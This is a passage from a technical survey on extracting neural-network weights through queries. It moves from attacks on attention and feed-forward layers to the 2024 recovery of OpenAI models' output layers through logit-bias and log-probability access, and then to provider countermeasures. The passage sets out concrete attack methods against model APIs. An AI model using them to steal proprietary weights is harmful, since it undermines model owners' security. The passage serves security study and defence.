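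The attack uses 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or roughly four for each parameter, and the longest input has 2H + 1 tokens. The attacker can choose every query before seeing any answers and needs only an upper bound on the number of heads. A low-rank version needs only O(Hrd) queries. In *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer*, Chen and Li (2024) instead studied learning from random examples. According to Kim and Kim, that method's running time is (dN)^O(H³) for inputs of N tokens, so the exponent can grow with the cube of the number of heads.

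### How many digits do several heads need?

Kim and Kim tested their method on layers with random weights, using answers and calculations with 180 significant digits. It recovered every head in every run, with errors below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The largest layers had a token dimension of 128, eight heads and 132,096 parameters, and each took 524,273 queries to recover.

Rounding only the oracle's answers to 64 bits made the attack fail in all but the smallest layers. A run counted as a success if it recovered every head, each with a total error below 0.01.

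| Token dimension | Heads | Successful runs with 64-bit answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 99 of 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 of 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 of 100 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 of 100 |

The fractions are hard to separate when two heads have similar scores. Two heads with r = 1 and r = 1.01, and c = 1 for both, give R(1) = 1.002488. A single head with r = 1.005 and c = 2 gives 1.002494, a difference of six parts in a million. Fitting more heads at once makes the problem worse. The method also needs 2d² − 1 fits, or 127 when the token dimension d is 8, and one bad fit can spoil the result.

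The 2^-51 accuracy that Wang and colleagues reported is therefore striking, because their layer had the same token dimension as the last row of the table and two more heads. This accuracy is close to the limit of a 64-bit number, so they must have used either numbers with more digits or a method that magnifies errors far less.

Rounding may protect a real attention layer less than the failures at 64 bits suggest. Kim and Kim assume that the oracle returns one number, but an attacker with block-level access would receive a whole vector. Its entries would all depend on the same r_h values, so each query would give the attacker many equations for them. The attacker could also discard fits that look unreliable and try other vectors. Still, the measurements would have to improve enormously before this method could separate dozens of heads using 16-bit outputs.

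### Adding the feed-forward network

A one-layer transformer passes the output of attention through an FFN, which hides that output from the attacker. Bhattamishra and colleagues remove the FFN's effect by sending each input twice, as X and as −X. Each attention score multiplies two tokens, so the minus signs cancel and the attention weights stay the same, but the averaged vector entering the FFN changes sign.

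If the FFN has no biases, negating its input changes a neuron's sum from 3 to −3. Subtracting the neuron's two outputs gives ReLU(3) − ReLU(−3) = 3, and a neuron whose sum was −3 gives −3. This removes the effect of the ReLU, so the difference between the two answers is a linear function of attention's output, and the attacker can use the single-head method with twice as many queries. The same subtraction would work for GELU and SiLU, which also satisfy f(x) − f(−x) = x. It wouldn't work for a gated FFN, because negating the input also negates the value sum.

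The attacker still has to recover the FFN. One-token inputs bypass the softmax, which leaves an ordinary network with one hidden layer, and Bhattamishra and colleagues assume that the attacker has a method for extracting it. One existing method requires the neurons' weight vectors to be linearly independent, which is impossible if the FFN has more hidden neurons than inputs, as transformer FFNs usually do. Daniely and Granot's algorithm has milder conditions. It doesn't directly cover networks without biases, but they conjecture that it could be adapted to them.

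Kim and Kim extend the subtraction to several heads and recover the FFN without needing a separate method or limiting its width. They find the neurons' boundaries with one-token inputs, then use longer inputs to determine how each head feeds each neuron. For an FFN with m neurons, the copy has at most 2m + 2 neurons. Their proof assumes that answers are exact and that certain coincidences between neurons don't occur. It guarantees only that the attack finishes after a finite number of queries, which is much weaker than a polynomial bound.

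Biases prevent the subtraction from cancelling the ReLU. With a bias of 1, a weighted sum of 3 gives ReLU(4) − ReLU(−2) = 4, and a weighted sum of 0.5 gives ReLU(1.5) − ReLU(0.5) = 1. The first sum is six times the second, but its result is only four times as large. Wang and colleagues report that they overcame this limitation for one-layer, single-head transformers and that their extractions succeeded in finite-precision experiments.

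### How close is this to deployed attention?

Language models usually apply a causal mask, which stops each token from using information from later ones. The mask doesn't affect these attacks on a single layer, because they read the output at the last token, which can use all the others.

Positional encodings are a bigger problem. Many models use rotary encodings (RoPE), which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on their positions. *RoPE attention is an exact forward-pass gradient step with softmax intact* (2026) explains that the score then depends on the distance between the two tokens. In effect, the head has a different W for each distance, so the equation (x₁ − x₂)ᵀWx₂ no longer holds.

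An attacker could probably adapt the single-head attack. In a head without biases, an all-zero token has a score and a value of zero at any distance. Sending a zero token followed by x₂ would therefore reveal x₂'s score with itself. The attacker could then replace the zero token with x₁ and solve for the score between x₁ and x₂.

RoPE is a more serious problem for the multi-head method because it gives the repeated copies of q different scores. Putting a varying number of zero tokens at the start of the input might solve this, since their scores would all be zero and the output would again be a sum of one fraction per head. This is only a sketch of an attack, and the same shortage of digits would limit it.

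The number of queries is less of an obstacle. A layer of width 4,096 with heads of dimension 128 typically has 32 heads. Kim and Kim's full method would take about 2.1 billion queries of at most 65 tokens each, and the low-rank version might take far fewer. The calculations would take a few trillion high-precision operations, which a large computer could easily do. But the attacker would have to separate 32 fractions at once, and in the experiments 64-bit answers were already too coarse to separate four.

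All these attacks also require sending arbitrary vectors such as q + u, which a fixed vocabulary of tokens doesn't allow. They recover at most one layer of attention.

*Finite Probes Suffice* (September 2026) goes beyond one layer to stacks of multi-head attention layers without biases or masks. It finds that a fixed set of inputs, the same for every model, can generally determine the weights when the observer can see the complete output of every layer for every token. That is much more access than the single number Kim and Kim use, and it means the observer doesn't have to work out a hidden layer's output from the layers after it.

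## What separates extracting one component from extracting a whole transformer?

The attacks on FFNs and attention layers rely on block-level access to one component. An attacker with such access to every component could recover a transformer piece by piece, without connecting the attacks. Hasan and Vassilev did part of this when they separately attacked all four FFNs of a small vision transformer.

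Customers of a language-model service can usually send only text and see only logits or more text. To use the attack by Shi and Fu on an FFN in the middle of the model, a customer would have to find text that produces each vector the attack needs, then work out the FFN's output from the model's final answer. Shi and Fu provide no procedure for either step, and they call this the main obstacle to attacking a complete language model.

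### What layer normalization hides

For each entry xᵢ of a vector, layer normalization computes

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μ)/√(σ² + ε)

and returns γᵢzᵢ + βᵢ. Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned parameters.

The vectors (2, 2, 6, 6), (7, 7, 11, 11) and (20, 20, 60, 60) all normalize to (−1, −1, 1, 1), ignoring the tiny effect of ε. The next component therefore can't respond to the original vector's mean or scale. Many recent language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use a variant of layer normalization that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean, so it removes only the scale.

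The learned parameters γ and β don't make extraction much harder. If the next component multiplies the result by a matrix W and adds a bias b, the attacker can combine γ with W and β with b. A copy with these combined weights computes the same function.

Losing the scale is more serious. To find the size of the gate weights, Shi and Fu compare very small inputs (typical entry size 0.04) with very large ones (typical entry size 30). Normalizing these inputs first would give them all a typical entry size of 1. An attacker who could send arbitrary vectors could use ε to get smaller normalized entries. With ε = 0.00001, for example, entries of about 0.0001 come out at about 0.03. But no input would give a typical size above 1.

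This limit probably also blocks one way of isolating a GELU neuron, which is to make the inputs so large that almost every other neuron leaves its curved zone. Multiplying a vector by 1,000 has almost no effect after normalization. The attacker could still push one neuron far into its linear zone by choosing an input that lines up with that neuron's weights, but couldn't do this to most neurons at once.

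For example, suppose an FFN has 4,096 inputs and 16,384 hidden neurons, with random weights, no biases, and sums that typically vary by about 1. The weight matrix can then stretch a vector to at most about 3 times its length. A normalized input has a squared length of 4,096, so the squares of all the sums can total at most about 9 × 4,096. Each neuron whose sum is outside the range from −3 to 3 adds at least 9 to that total, so at most about 4,096 neurons, or a quarter, can be outside it at once. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result, and trained weights can stretch some inputs much further than random ones.

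Normalization also adds curvature, because it divides every entry by a number that depends on all the others. Hasan and Vassilev show that a Hessian measured before the normalization contains extra terms, which depend on the normalization's curvature and the FFN's slopes. The attacker knows the normalization formula but would have to measure the slopes and separate the normalization's curvature from the FFN's. Hasan and Vassilev avoid this problem by inserting their queries after the normalization.

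The single-head attention attack should be less affected. It can use almost any two tokens with different values, so the attacker could choose vectors that already have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

### What residual connections do to the signal

With block-level access, residual connections don't hinder an attacker, who can subtract the vector they sent. The curvature attack doesn't need this subtraction because, as Hasan and Vassilev point out, a residual connection only adds a linear function of the input, which has zero second derivative.

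In a complete model, each component adds its output to a running total, and every later component takes that total as input. In Llama 3.1 405B, 250 more attention layers and FFNs follow the first FFN. The attacker sees the first FFN's effect only after all of them have acted on it.

Later layers cause less trouble in a ReLU network. Near a critical point they act as a fixed linear function, so they only multiply the bend by a constant. The later parts of a transformer are smooth and add their own curvature. If a component computes u(x) and the rest of the model applies a function G, the second derivative of the final output is

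G′(u)·u″ + G″(u)·(u′)²

Suppose u′ = 1, u″ = 0.1, G′ = 2 and G″ = 0.5. The attacker measures a second derivative of 0.7, but only 0.2 of it comes from the component's curvature. The other 0.5 comes from the curvature of G, which includes every later block. The attacker can't separate the two parts without knowing something about G.

Residual connections might help the attacker in another way. In a deep ReLU network, inactive neurons can leave so few directions of change that the attacker doesn't get enough independent equations for later layers. A residual connection also passes on the original vector, so fewer directions should be lost. The published attacks on deep ReLU networks don't test this because their targets have no residual connections.

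### Choosing words instead of numbers

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives the attacker 100,000 fixed embedding vectors to choose from. To estimate a second derivative, the attacker needs outputs at several points close together. Shi and Fu usually used steps of about 0.003 in their high-precision tests, and Hasan and Vassilev used 0.01. The vocabulary is very unlikely to contain a token whose embedding is 0.003 away from the embedding of "cat" in a chosen direction.

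Other steps in the component attacks also need vectors that are probably missing from the vocabulary. Shi and Fu compare the outputs for x and −x, as do Bhattamishra and colleagues in their attack on a one-layer transformer. Kim and Kim add vectors to work out which measurements belong to the same attention head.

Longer prompts offer far more choice, since there are 10^50 possible sequences of ten tokens. But even a huge collection of vectors leaves large gaps in a space with thousands of dimensions. Among a trillion random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest two would be about 81 degrees apart. Similar prompts produce similar internal vectors, so an attacker could find closer pairs, but they couldn't freely choose the direction of the difference between them.

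Some attacks need much less control. The single-head attack gets a linear equation from any two tokens with different values. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion ordered pairs, while W has 16.8 million unknown entries at a width of 4,096. If the attacker knew the embeddings and could see the head's output, ordinary tokens might be enough to recover W.

Attention can also mix tokens' value vectors in fractional amounts. Suppose a head gives equal weight to every position, and the prompt contains 600 copies of token A and 400 of token B. The head then returns 0.6 times A's value vector plus 0.4 times B's. Replacing one copy of A with B moves the result by a thousandth of the difference between the two value vectors. With a long prompt, an attacker could therefore change the first attention layer's output in small steps. However, the attacker could move it only along differences between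 value vectors, and positional encodings would make the weights unequal. This method is a possible starting point for an attack, but it doesn't give the attacker control over a vector ten blocks later.

A service that accepted embedding vectors instead of tokens would remove these restrictions at the model's input. The attacker could negate vectors, add them together and change them in tiny steps, but still could not directly control the inputs to later blocks.

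Images fall between the two. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels per colour, so the smallest change is about 0.004 of the full range, similar to the step sizes in the FFN attacks. But changing pixels may not move the model's internal vectors in every direction. In the vision transformers that Hasan and Vassilev attacked, each 4 × 4 image patch contains 48 colour values, while the internal vectors have 64 entries. If the model converts patches to vectors with the usual linear map, changing a patch can move its vector in at most 48 independent directions. Any resizing or compression before the image reaches the model would further reduce the attacker's control.

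### Expert routing makes the output jump

In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, the router picks the experts with the highest scores, so the output can jump when a small change to the input alters that choice.

Suppose a router chooses between two experts and their scores tie at x = 0.5. Near that point, expert A returns 3 and expert B returns 1. A step across the tie changes the output by 2, however short the step. A second difference that includes one point on the far side will also be about 2. Dividing it by the square of the step size h to estimate the curvature gives about 20,000 when h is 0.01, although neither expert is curved.

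An attacker who measures curvature must keep all the queries for each measurement on the same side of every routing boundary. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 blocks with routers, and each router picks 8 of 256 experts for every token. A change in the input that leaves one router's choice unchanged could easily alter another's. When two experts' scores are almost equal, rounding could even send identical queries to different experts.

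Jumps are also easier to detect than bends, so routing might help an attacker with access to a single mixture-of-experts block. In a simple router, each score is a weighted sum of the inputs, so two experts tie along a flat boundary. An attacker who located enough points on that boundary could recover the difference between the two experts' router weights, up to scale. Away from the boundaries, only the chosen experts contribute to the output, so the attacker would have fewer neurons to separate at a time. Zhang and colleagues exploited a different kind of jump, caused by integer wraparound, in their attack on privacy-preserving systems. It is still an open question whether routing would help or hinder an attack on a full model.

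### Can the component attacks be chained?

Researchers have already combined attention and FFN recovery in one-layer transformers. The model Bhattamishra and colleagues analyse has no layer normalization or residual connections, and its FFN produces the final output directly.

The method doesn't carry over to a second layer. It removes the effect of the ReLU by subtracting the outputs for X and −X. But if a neuron's sum is 3 for X and −3 for −X, its outputs are 3 and 0, and the method would work on a second attention layer only if that layer's inputs were 3 and −3. With 3 and 0, the second layer's attention weights would generally differ between the two queries, so subtracting the final outputs would no longer isolate a simple function.

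One-token inputs are more useful because they bypass the softmax in every block at once. Each attention layer then just multiplies its input by fixed matrices, so the transformer reduces to a deep network of FFNs and linear maps, with normalization and residual connections. An attacker who could send any real-valued vector as the single token could try to extract this network first and recover the attention scores later with longer inputs.

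This network would still be far deeper than any that researchers have extracted. Text-only access makes the problem harder still, because the attacker has only as many possible one-token inputs as there are entries in the vocabulary.

An attacker could also start from the model's output. If they had recovered the output layer, they could use the logits to calculate the normalized vector that enters it. This would reveal the last block's output, apart from whatever the final normalization hides, but not that block's input. An attacker who instead started from the embeddings, and knew them, could calculate the first block's input but would see its output only after all the later blocks had transformed it.

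Even if the attacker found a way to begin, errors in the recovered blocks would affect the next one. Biswas and colleagues prove a bound on this effect for fully connected ReLU and Leaky ReLU networks. If θ is the angle between a neuron's true and recovered directions, then

sin θ ≤ 2ε/δ

where ε measures the combined error in the equations, including errors in the copy of the earlier layers. The number δ is the smallest nonzero singular value of the true equations, and it is small when the equations barely determine the answer. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the recovered direction could be wrong by up to about 12 degrees. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, but an attack that solves equations block by block would face the same kind of problem.

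The component copies produced so far may not be accurate enough to use in attacking the next block, even if they work well inside the original model. When Shi and Fu attacked a Qwen FFN running in bfloat16, most of the gate directions they recovered were nearly perfect, but the worst was almost perpendicular to the true one. Only 2.19% of the recovered weights matched the stored values exactly. Hasan and Vassilev's FFN copies usually left their image classifiers' decisions unchanged, but the average correlation between matching hidden features was only 0.71 for GELU and 0.81 for SiLU.

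There appears to be no published end-to-end extraction of two or more transformer blocks.

### When part of the model is public

Extraction is much easier if the owner built the model from a public one. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) studied a case where both the owner and the attacker fine-tune a public language model such as BERT for a particular task. The attacker distilled the owner's model rather than recovering its weights, and didn't need real training data to do it. Random sequences of words, combined with some task-specific rules, were good enough queries for tasks such as question answering.

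Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) introduced algebraic methods to this setting in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*. According to Hasan and Vassilev, the target had a public encoder, which turns text into a vector, and a private classification layer. The attack is "grey-box" because the attacker knows part of the model.

If the owner hasn't changed the public encoder, the attacker can run it on a text to get a vector h, then send the same text to the service. If the private layer is linear, each logit equals w · h + b, where w and b are unknown. The base version of BERT produces vectors with 768 entries, so 769 texts with sufficiently varied vectors determine the weights and bias for every class. Full probabilities also work, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their logits. The attacker doesn't need small steps or real-valued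 inputs, since they can calculate the private layer's input.

This advantage shrinks if the owner also trains the encoder privately. The attacker's vectors then differ from the target's, and the equations give the wrong weights. The method therefore works better against a company that adds a small private layer to an open model than against a developer that keeps every layer secret.

*Gecko* (2026) tests a later system with a public image encoder and a private one-layer head. In one experiment, attackers trained imitations using 6,400 queries. Accuracy on the task was 85.71% when the attacker could adjust all the imitation's layers, 83.38% when they kept the main part of the public encoder fixed, and only 55.81% when they kept the whole encoder fixed. Reusing public parts gave no consistent advantage across the query budgets tested.

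That result measures how well imitations perform after training, not whether an attacker can solve for the head, so it doesn't contradict the algebra above. If the head is linear and the service returns full logits or probabilities, solving equations could work much better than training.

An attacker can also recover some weights directly and train the rest. Biswas and colleagues do this for fully connected networks, keeping the recovered weight directions fixed during training. On two small artificial networks, the copies agreed with the targets on 98.9% to 99.92% of 5,000 new inputs. On two CIFAR-10 networks, agreement was only 56.40% and 58.29%, although the copies beat ordinary distillation on three measures. These extractions were assisted, so they don't show that a real attacker would gain anything over distillation.

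Someone attacking a transformer could try the same combination, for example by holding a recovered output layer fixed and training the blocks before it. This would be worthwhile only if the recovered weights improved the copy more than spending the same queries on distillation would. A fair test would give both methods the same number of queries and no access to the target's internal values.

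## How much of a production language model has been recovered through its API?

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one complete layer, the output layer, from each of two deployed OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They had only a paying customer's access to the company's API (the interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model). The attack starts at the output layer, the final matrix that produces the logits, and doesn't need anything from the layers before it.

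### How the logits reveal the last layer

Let h be the hidden vector that enters the output layer, and let W be the layer's matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logits are

z = Wh

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the hidden width, which is the length of h. LLaMA 7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096. The model calculates all 32,000 logits from the 4,096 numbers in h, so the logits can vary in at most 4,096 independent directions.

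Suppose a model has four tokens, A to D, and a hidden width of two. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The attacker sends three prompts and sees the logits but not the hidden vectors.

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C | Logit of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

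The third set of logits is the second minus the first. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two sets, because every vector with two entries is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The logits span a two-dimensional space, so the attacker learns that the hidden width is two.

The attacker can then write the first two sets of logits as the columns of a matrix, whose rows are (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). This matrix equals WG, where G is an unknown 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the first two hidden vectors. The attacker can't determine G from the logits, because a model with this matrix as its output layer and hidden vectors of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1) would produce exactly the same logits for the three prompts.

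In a real model, rounding errors keep the logits from lying exactly in a smaller space. The attacker therefore collects more sets of logits than the hidden width and applies a singular value decomposition, whose singular values measure how strongly the logits vary in each direction. These values drop sharply once only rounding error remains, so the number of values before the drop estimates the hidden width. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the estimate was 2,047, give or take one. The same decomposition gives an estimate of WG.

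This attack avoids most of the difficulties of the component attacks. The attacker doesn't have to choose the hidden vectors, know them, or change them in tiny steps. Random prompts work if their hidden vectors point in enough different directions. Low precision also does little to hinder the attack. When Carlini and colleagues reduced LLaMA 7B's precision from 16 bits to 8 or 4, they recovered the same width from the same number of queries.

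"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" tested its attack on six open models and found the width almost exactly in five. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where the attack found 757 instead of 768. At the model's default precision, its hidden vectors varied in only 757 directions. In 64-bit arithmetic, they varied in all 768, but very little in the last dozen or so. The attack can therefore underestimate the width if a model barely uses some of its dimensions.

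### What the attack recovered in 2024

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker could combine these two features to reconstruct all the logits for a prompt, apart from an unknown constant added to every one.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that were available on 1 January 2024 and recovered the width of each. OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models.

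| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the matrix | Error in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 | 0.0005 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 | 0.0007 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | not attempted |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | not attempted |

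The researchers found ada's width with fewer than 2 million queries and recovered its matrix with fewer than 20 million. They didn't extract the matrices of the three newer models, to keep those weights secure.

The error is the root-mean-square difference between the recovered and true weights, after the researchers chose the G that best aligned the two matrices. An attacker couldn't choose G this way, because it requires the true weights. But the alignment can't explain the close match, because it adjusts only 1,024 numbers to fit each column of ada's matrix, which has about 50,000 entries, one per token. In the tests on open models, a randomly initialised matrix had an error of about 0.02, roughly 30 to 40 times the errors for ada and babbage.

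For ada, the unknown G contains about a million numbers, while the output matrix contains 51 million. The attack therefore determined about 98% of this layer's degrees of freedom. The layer's share of the whole model depends on the model's size.

| Model | Size of the output matrix | Weights in it | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 model of ada's width | 50,257 × 1,024 | 51 million | 15% |
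| GPT-3 model of babbage's width | 50,257 × 2,048 | 103 million | 8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 32,000 × 4,096 | 131 million | 2% |
| LLaMA 65B | 32,000 × 8,192 | 262 million | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128,256 × 16,384 | 2.1 billion | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 129,280 × 7,168 | 927 million | 0.14% |

In the first two rows, ada and babbage are assumed to be OpenAI's GPT-3 models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, whose widths match theirs. The output layer generally holds a smaller share of the weights in larger models because doubling the width doubles the number of weights in that layer but roughly quadruples the number in each block.

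### A second estimate for GPT-3.5

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness, which they describe in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They still estimated the model's width at 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and corrupted outputs add false dimensions. About 500 bad outputs would be enough to make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600.

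Their explanation is plausible, partly because OpenAI's API sometimes gave different answers to identical queries, which the researchers had to correct for. But the argument from powers of two is weak, because some models have widths that aren't powers of two. Carlini and colleagues found a width of 1,536 for babbage-002, and two of the original LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. A width of 4,608, which Google later used in Gemma 2 27B, would fit the measured range even if no outputs were corrupted.

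Carlini and colleagues withheld their figures for GPT-3.5's width, so their results can't settle the question. They also attacked different versions of the model, which might not have had the same width. Their measurements are more trustworthy than the estimate of 4,096 because OpenAI confirmed them, while nobody has publicly confirmed the estimate.

Finlayson and colleagues suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, because most known transformers of width 4,096 do. They noted that the total could be much higher in a mixture-of-experts model. Width alone gives only a rough idea of a model's size.

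They also saw a legitimate use for the leak. The space that a model's logits span works as a signature, because two models are very unlikely to share it. In one test, an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M fitted that checkpoint's space but not the spaces of the checkpoints just before and after it. A customer could check this signature to detect an unannounced update. If the answers change but the space stays the same, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers.

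### How much of the matrix stays unknown

An attacker can learn more about G from the normalization just before the output layer. If the attacker counts the learned scaling as part of W, the hidden vectors all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid. Fitting an ellipsoid to the logits determines G up to a rotation. The attacker cannot recover the rotation from the logits, because rotating the hidden vectors and adjusting W to compensate leaves every logit unchanged.

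Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this refinement only on a model with 14 million parameters. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) recovered the ellipsoid of a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. They consider the method infeasible for production models. The number of queries grows slightly faster than the cube of the width, and the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width.

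At a width of 4,096, the ellipsoid has about 8.4 million unknowns, so the attacker would need at least that many sets of outputs, each covering at least 4,096 tokens. At 20 tokens per query, that comes to about 1.7 billion queries. Solving 8.4 million linear equations by the standard method would take about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. A large computing cluster could manage that, so the queries may be the bigger obstacle.

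### Why the method stops at the last layer

The attack works because the map from the hidden vector to the logits is linear. If the output layer ended in an activation function, counting the dimensions spanned by the outputs would no longer give the width of the hidden vector. For example, suppose a single number t passes through two ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, t) and max(0, −t). The outputs are (1, 0) when t is 1 and (0, 1) when t is −1, so they span two dimensions even though both come from one number.

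The same problem arises one step below the output layer, at the normalization and the last block's FFN. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, illustrated it with a toy model in which inputs that varied in 8 directions passed through a nonlinear layer with 32 neurons and a residual connection. The resulting hidden vectors spanned 40 dimensions. Testing small neighbourhoods of those vectors instead gave the correct figure of 7 or 8. An attacker could therefore detect the nonlinear layer, but this didn't reveal its weights.

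Khilar argues that the barrier is mainly a lack of information, which a cleverer method wouldn't overcome. In the toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the nonlinear layer's first matrix could change without affecting any output, because the inputs never used 56 of the 64 available directions. An attacker couldn't recover those weights exactly, but wouldn't need to in order to build a working copy, since they have no effect. The example also depends on inputs that use very few of the available directions, whereas the hidden vectors that Carlini and colleagues measured in real models used nearly all of them, at least at the output layer.

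Carlini and colleagues say they see no obvious way to extend their attack. In a post about the work, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they answer "Probably not" to whether it could steal a whole model, because even one nonlinear step breaks the attack.

### What providers changed

According to the post, the researchers discovered the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They warned the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies restricted queries that combined log-probabilities with adjustments to token scores. OpenAI stopped letting adjustments affect the log-probabilities it returned. Anthropic had never let customers adjust token scores, so the attack didn't work on its models.

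These changes made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Carlini and colleagues also developed slower methods that need only the model's chosen token, as long as customers can still adjust scores. They estimated that also having log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times cheaper. In June 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* described OpenAI's API as still offering enough information to work out any token's log-probability with extra queries.

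Removing score adjustments would stop all of these methods, but some customers use them to block unwanted words or control the format of an answer. An owner could instead add noise to the logits. Khilar's simulations suggest that noise protects the weights better than the width. In a toy model of width 64, the estimated width was still 64 when the noise was as large as the logits, but the error in the recovered matrix was about 12,000 times larger than with the weakest noise tested.

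An owner could also disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding columns to its output matrix and feeding them random numbers, chosen so that they barely affected the model's predictions. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes other changes to the logits, inspired by methods for marking AI-generated text, to stop attackers from finding the width.

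### What APIs return now

OpenAI's API returns different amounts of information for different models. In the developer forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user shared a working request for the 20 highest log-probabilities from GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page says the supported options may differ for reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before answering. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted the error message they expected from the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". That thread was last active in March 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

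How much can be recovered can also depend on how a customer connects, as with Google's models. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported that a request for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash had failed. According to a reply, Gemini didn't yet support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. Other researchers did obtain log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0, as described below.

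*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports the broadest count. It tested the models available through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, each a particular model from a particular provider, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Azure and Fireworks AI gave 5 per token, xAI gave 8, and the others gave 20. This count is a poor measure of how many secret models are exposed, because many endpoints on OpenRouter serve models whose weights are already public.

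The log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens aren't enough on their own for the 2024 attack, because the attacker needs the logits of the same few thousand tokens for every prompt. The top 20 change from one prompt to the next.

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes how to infer the number format of a model's logits from a single API call. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from each, so the researchers searched for a constant that, when added back, turned all 20 values into numbers that a particular format can represent. They concluded that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 use 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use bfloat16. The last-layer attack tolerates logits as coarse as bfloat16 much better than the attacks on ReLU networks do.

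In the newest extension, *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) found a way to recover the constant that the earlier attacks left unknown. Their method needs no log-probabilities, only the tokens that a model chooses after a customer adjusts the tokens' scores. This would be impossible in exact arithmetic, because the constant never affects which token scores highest. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two. An adjusted score just above 32 is therefore rounded more coarsely than one just below it, and this can change which token scores highest in a near tie.

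Chen and Gong tested the method on Qwen3-0.6B, an open model, with three widely used server programs. It succeeded on all 128 inputs with each program. They also recovered the whole output matrix of a small trained model, up to the usual unknown G, using only the model's output tokens. That matrix was only 512 × 64. The theory behind the method also assumes that identical queries always produce identical logits, which commercial servers don't guarantee.

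Knowing the constant gives a thief little practical advantage, because the constant has no effect on the model's probabilities. The work matters more as evidence that an API can leak information about the model's logits even when it returns only text. Chen and Gong propose subtracting the largest logit from all the others before applying a customer's adjustments. In their controlled tests, this removed every difference they had detected and didn't change the model's choice of token.

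## What do the results imply for the risk of weight theft?

Researchers have publicly demonstrated cryptanalytic extraction of only one part of commercial language models, the output layer. Extracting the rest of a frontier model's weights this way would be much harder, and a thief has other ways to get them. Smaller models, and systems that reveal their internal values, are more vulnerable.

### Could a customer extract a frontier model?

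The table compares what attacks on inner layers have generally needed with what a customer of a commercial language model usually gets.

| | Needed for the attacks | Available through a typical API |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | real-valued vectors, changed in tiny steps | text, sometimes images |
| Outputs | the full numerical output of a small network or a single component | text, sometimes with up to 20 log-probabilities per token |
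| Precision | usually 64-bit for deep networks | often 16-bit or lower |
| Architecture | usually known in advance | mostly secret |
| Queries | hundreds of millions for eight narrow layers | paid, limited and monitored |

The limits on inputs and outputs matter most, because a bigger budget wouldn't give a customer access to the middle of the model. If somebody found a way around those limits, low precision would still hinder extraction.

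Keeping the architecture secret is probably the weakest barrier. Attackers can already work out the architecture of some small networks from queries alone. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) also points out that an architecture is easier to steal than the weights, since an engineer can remember it and many more employees need to know it.

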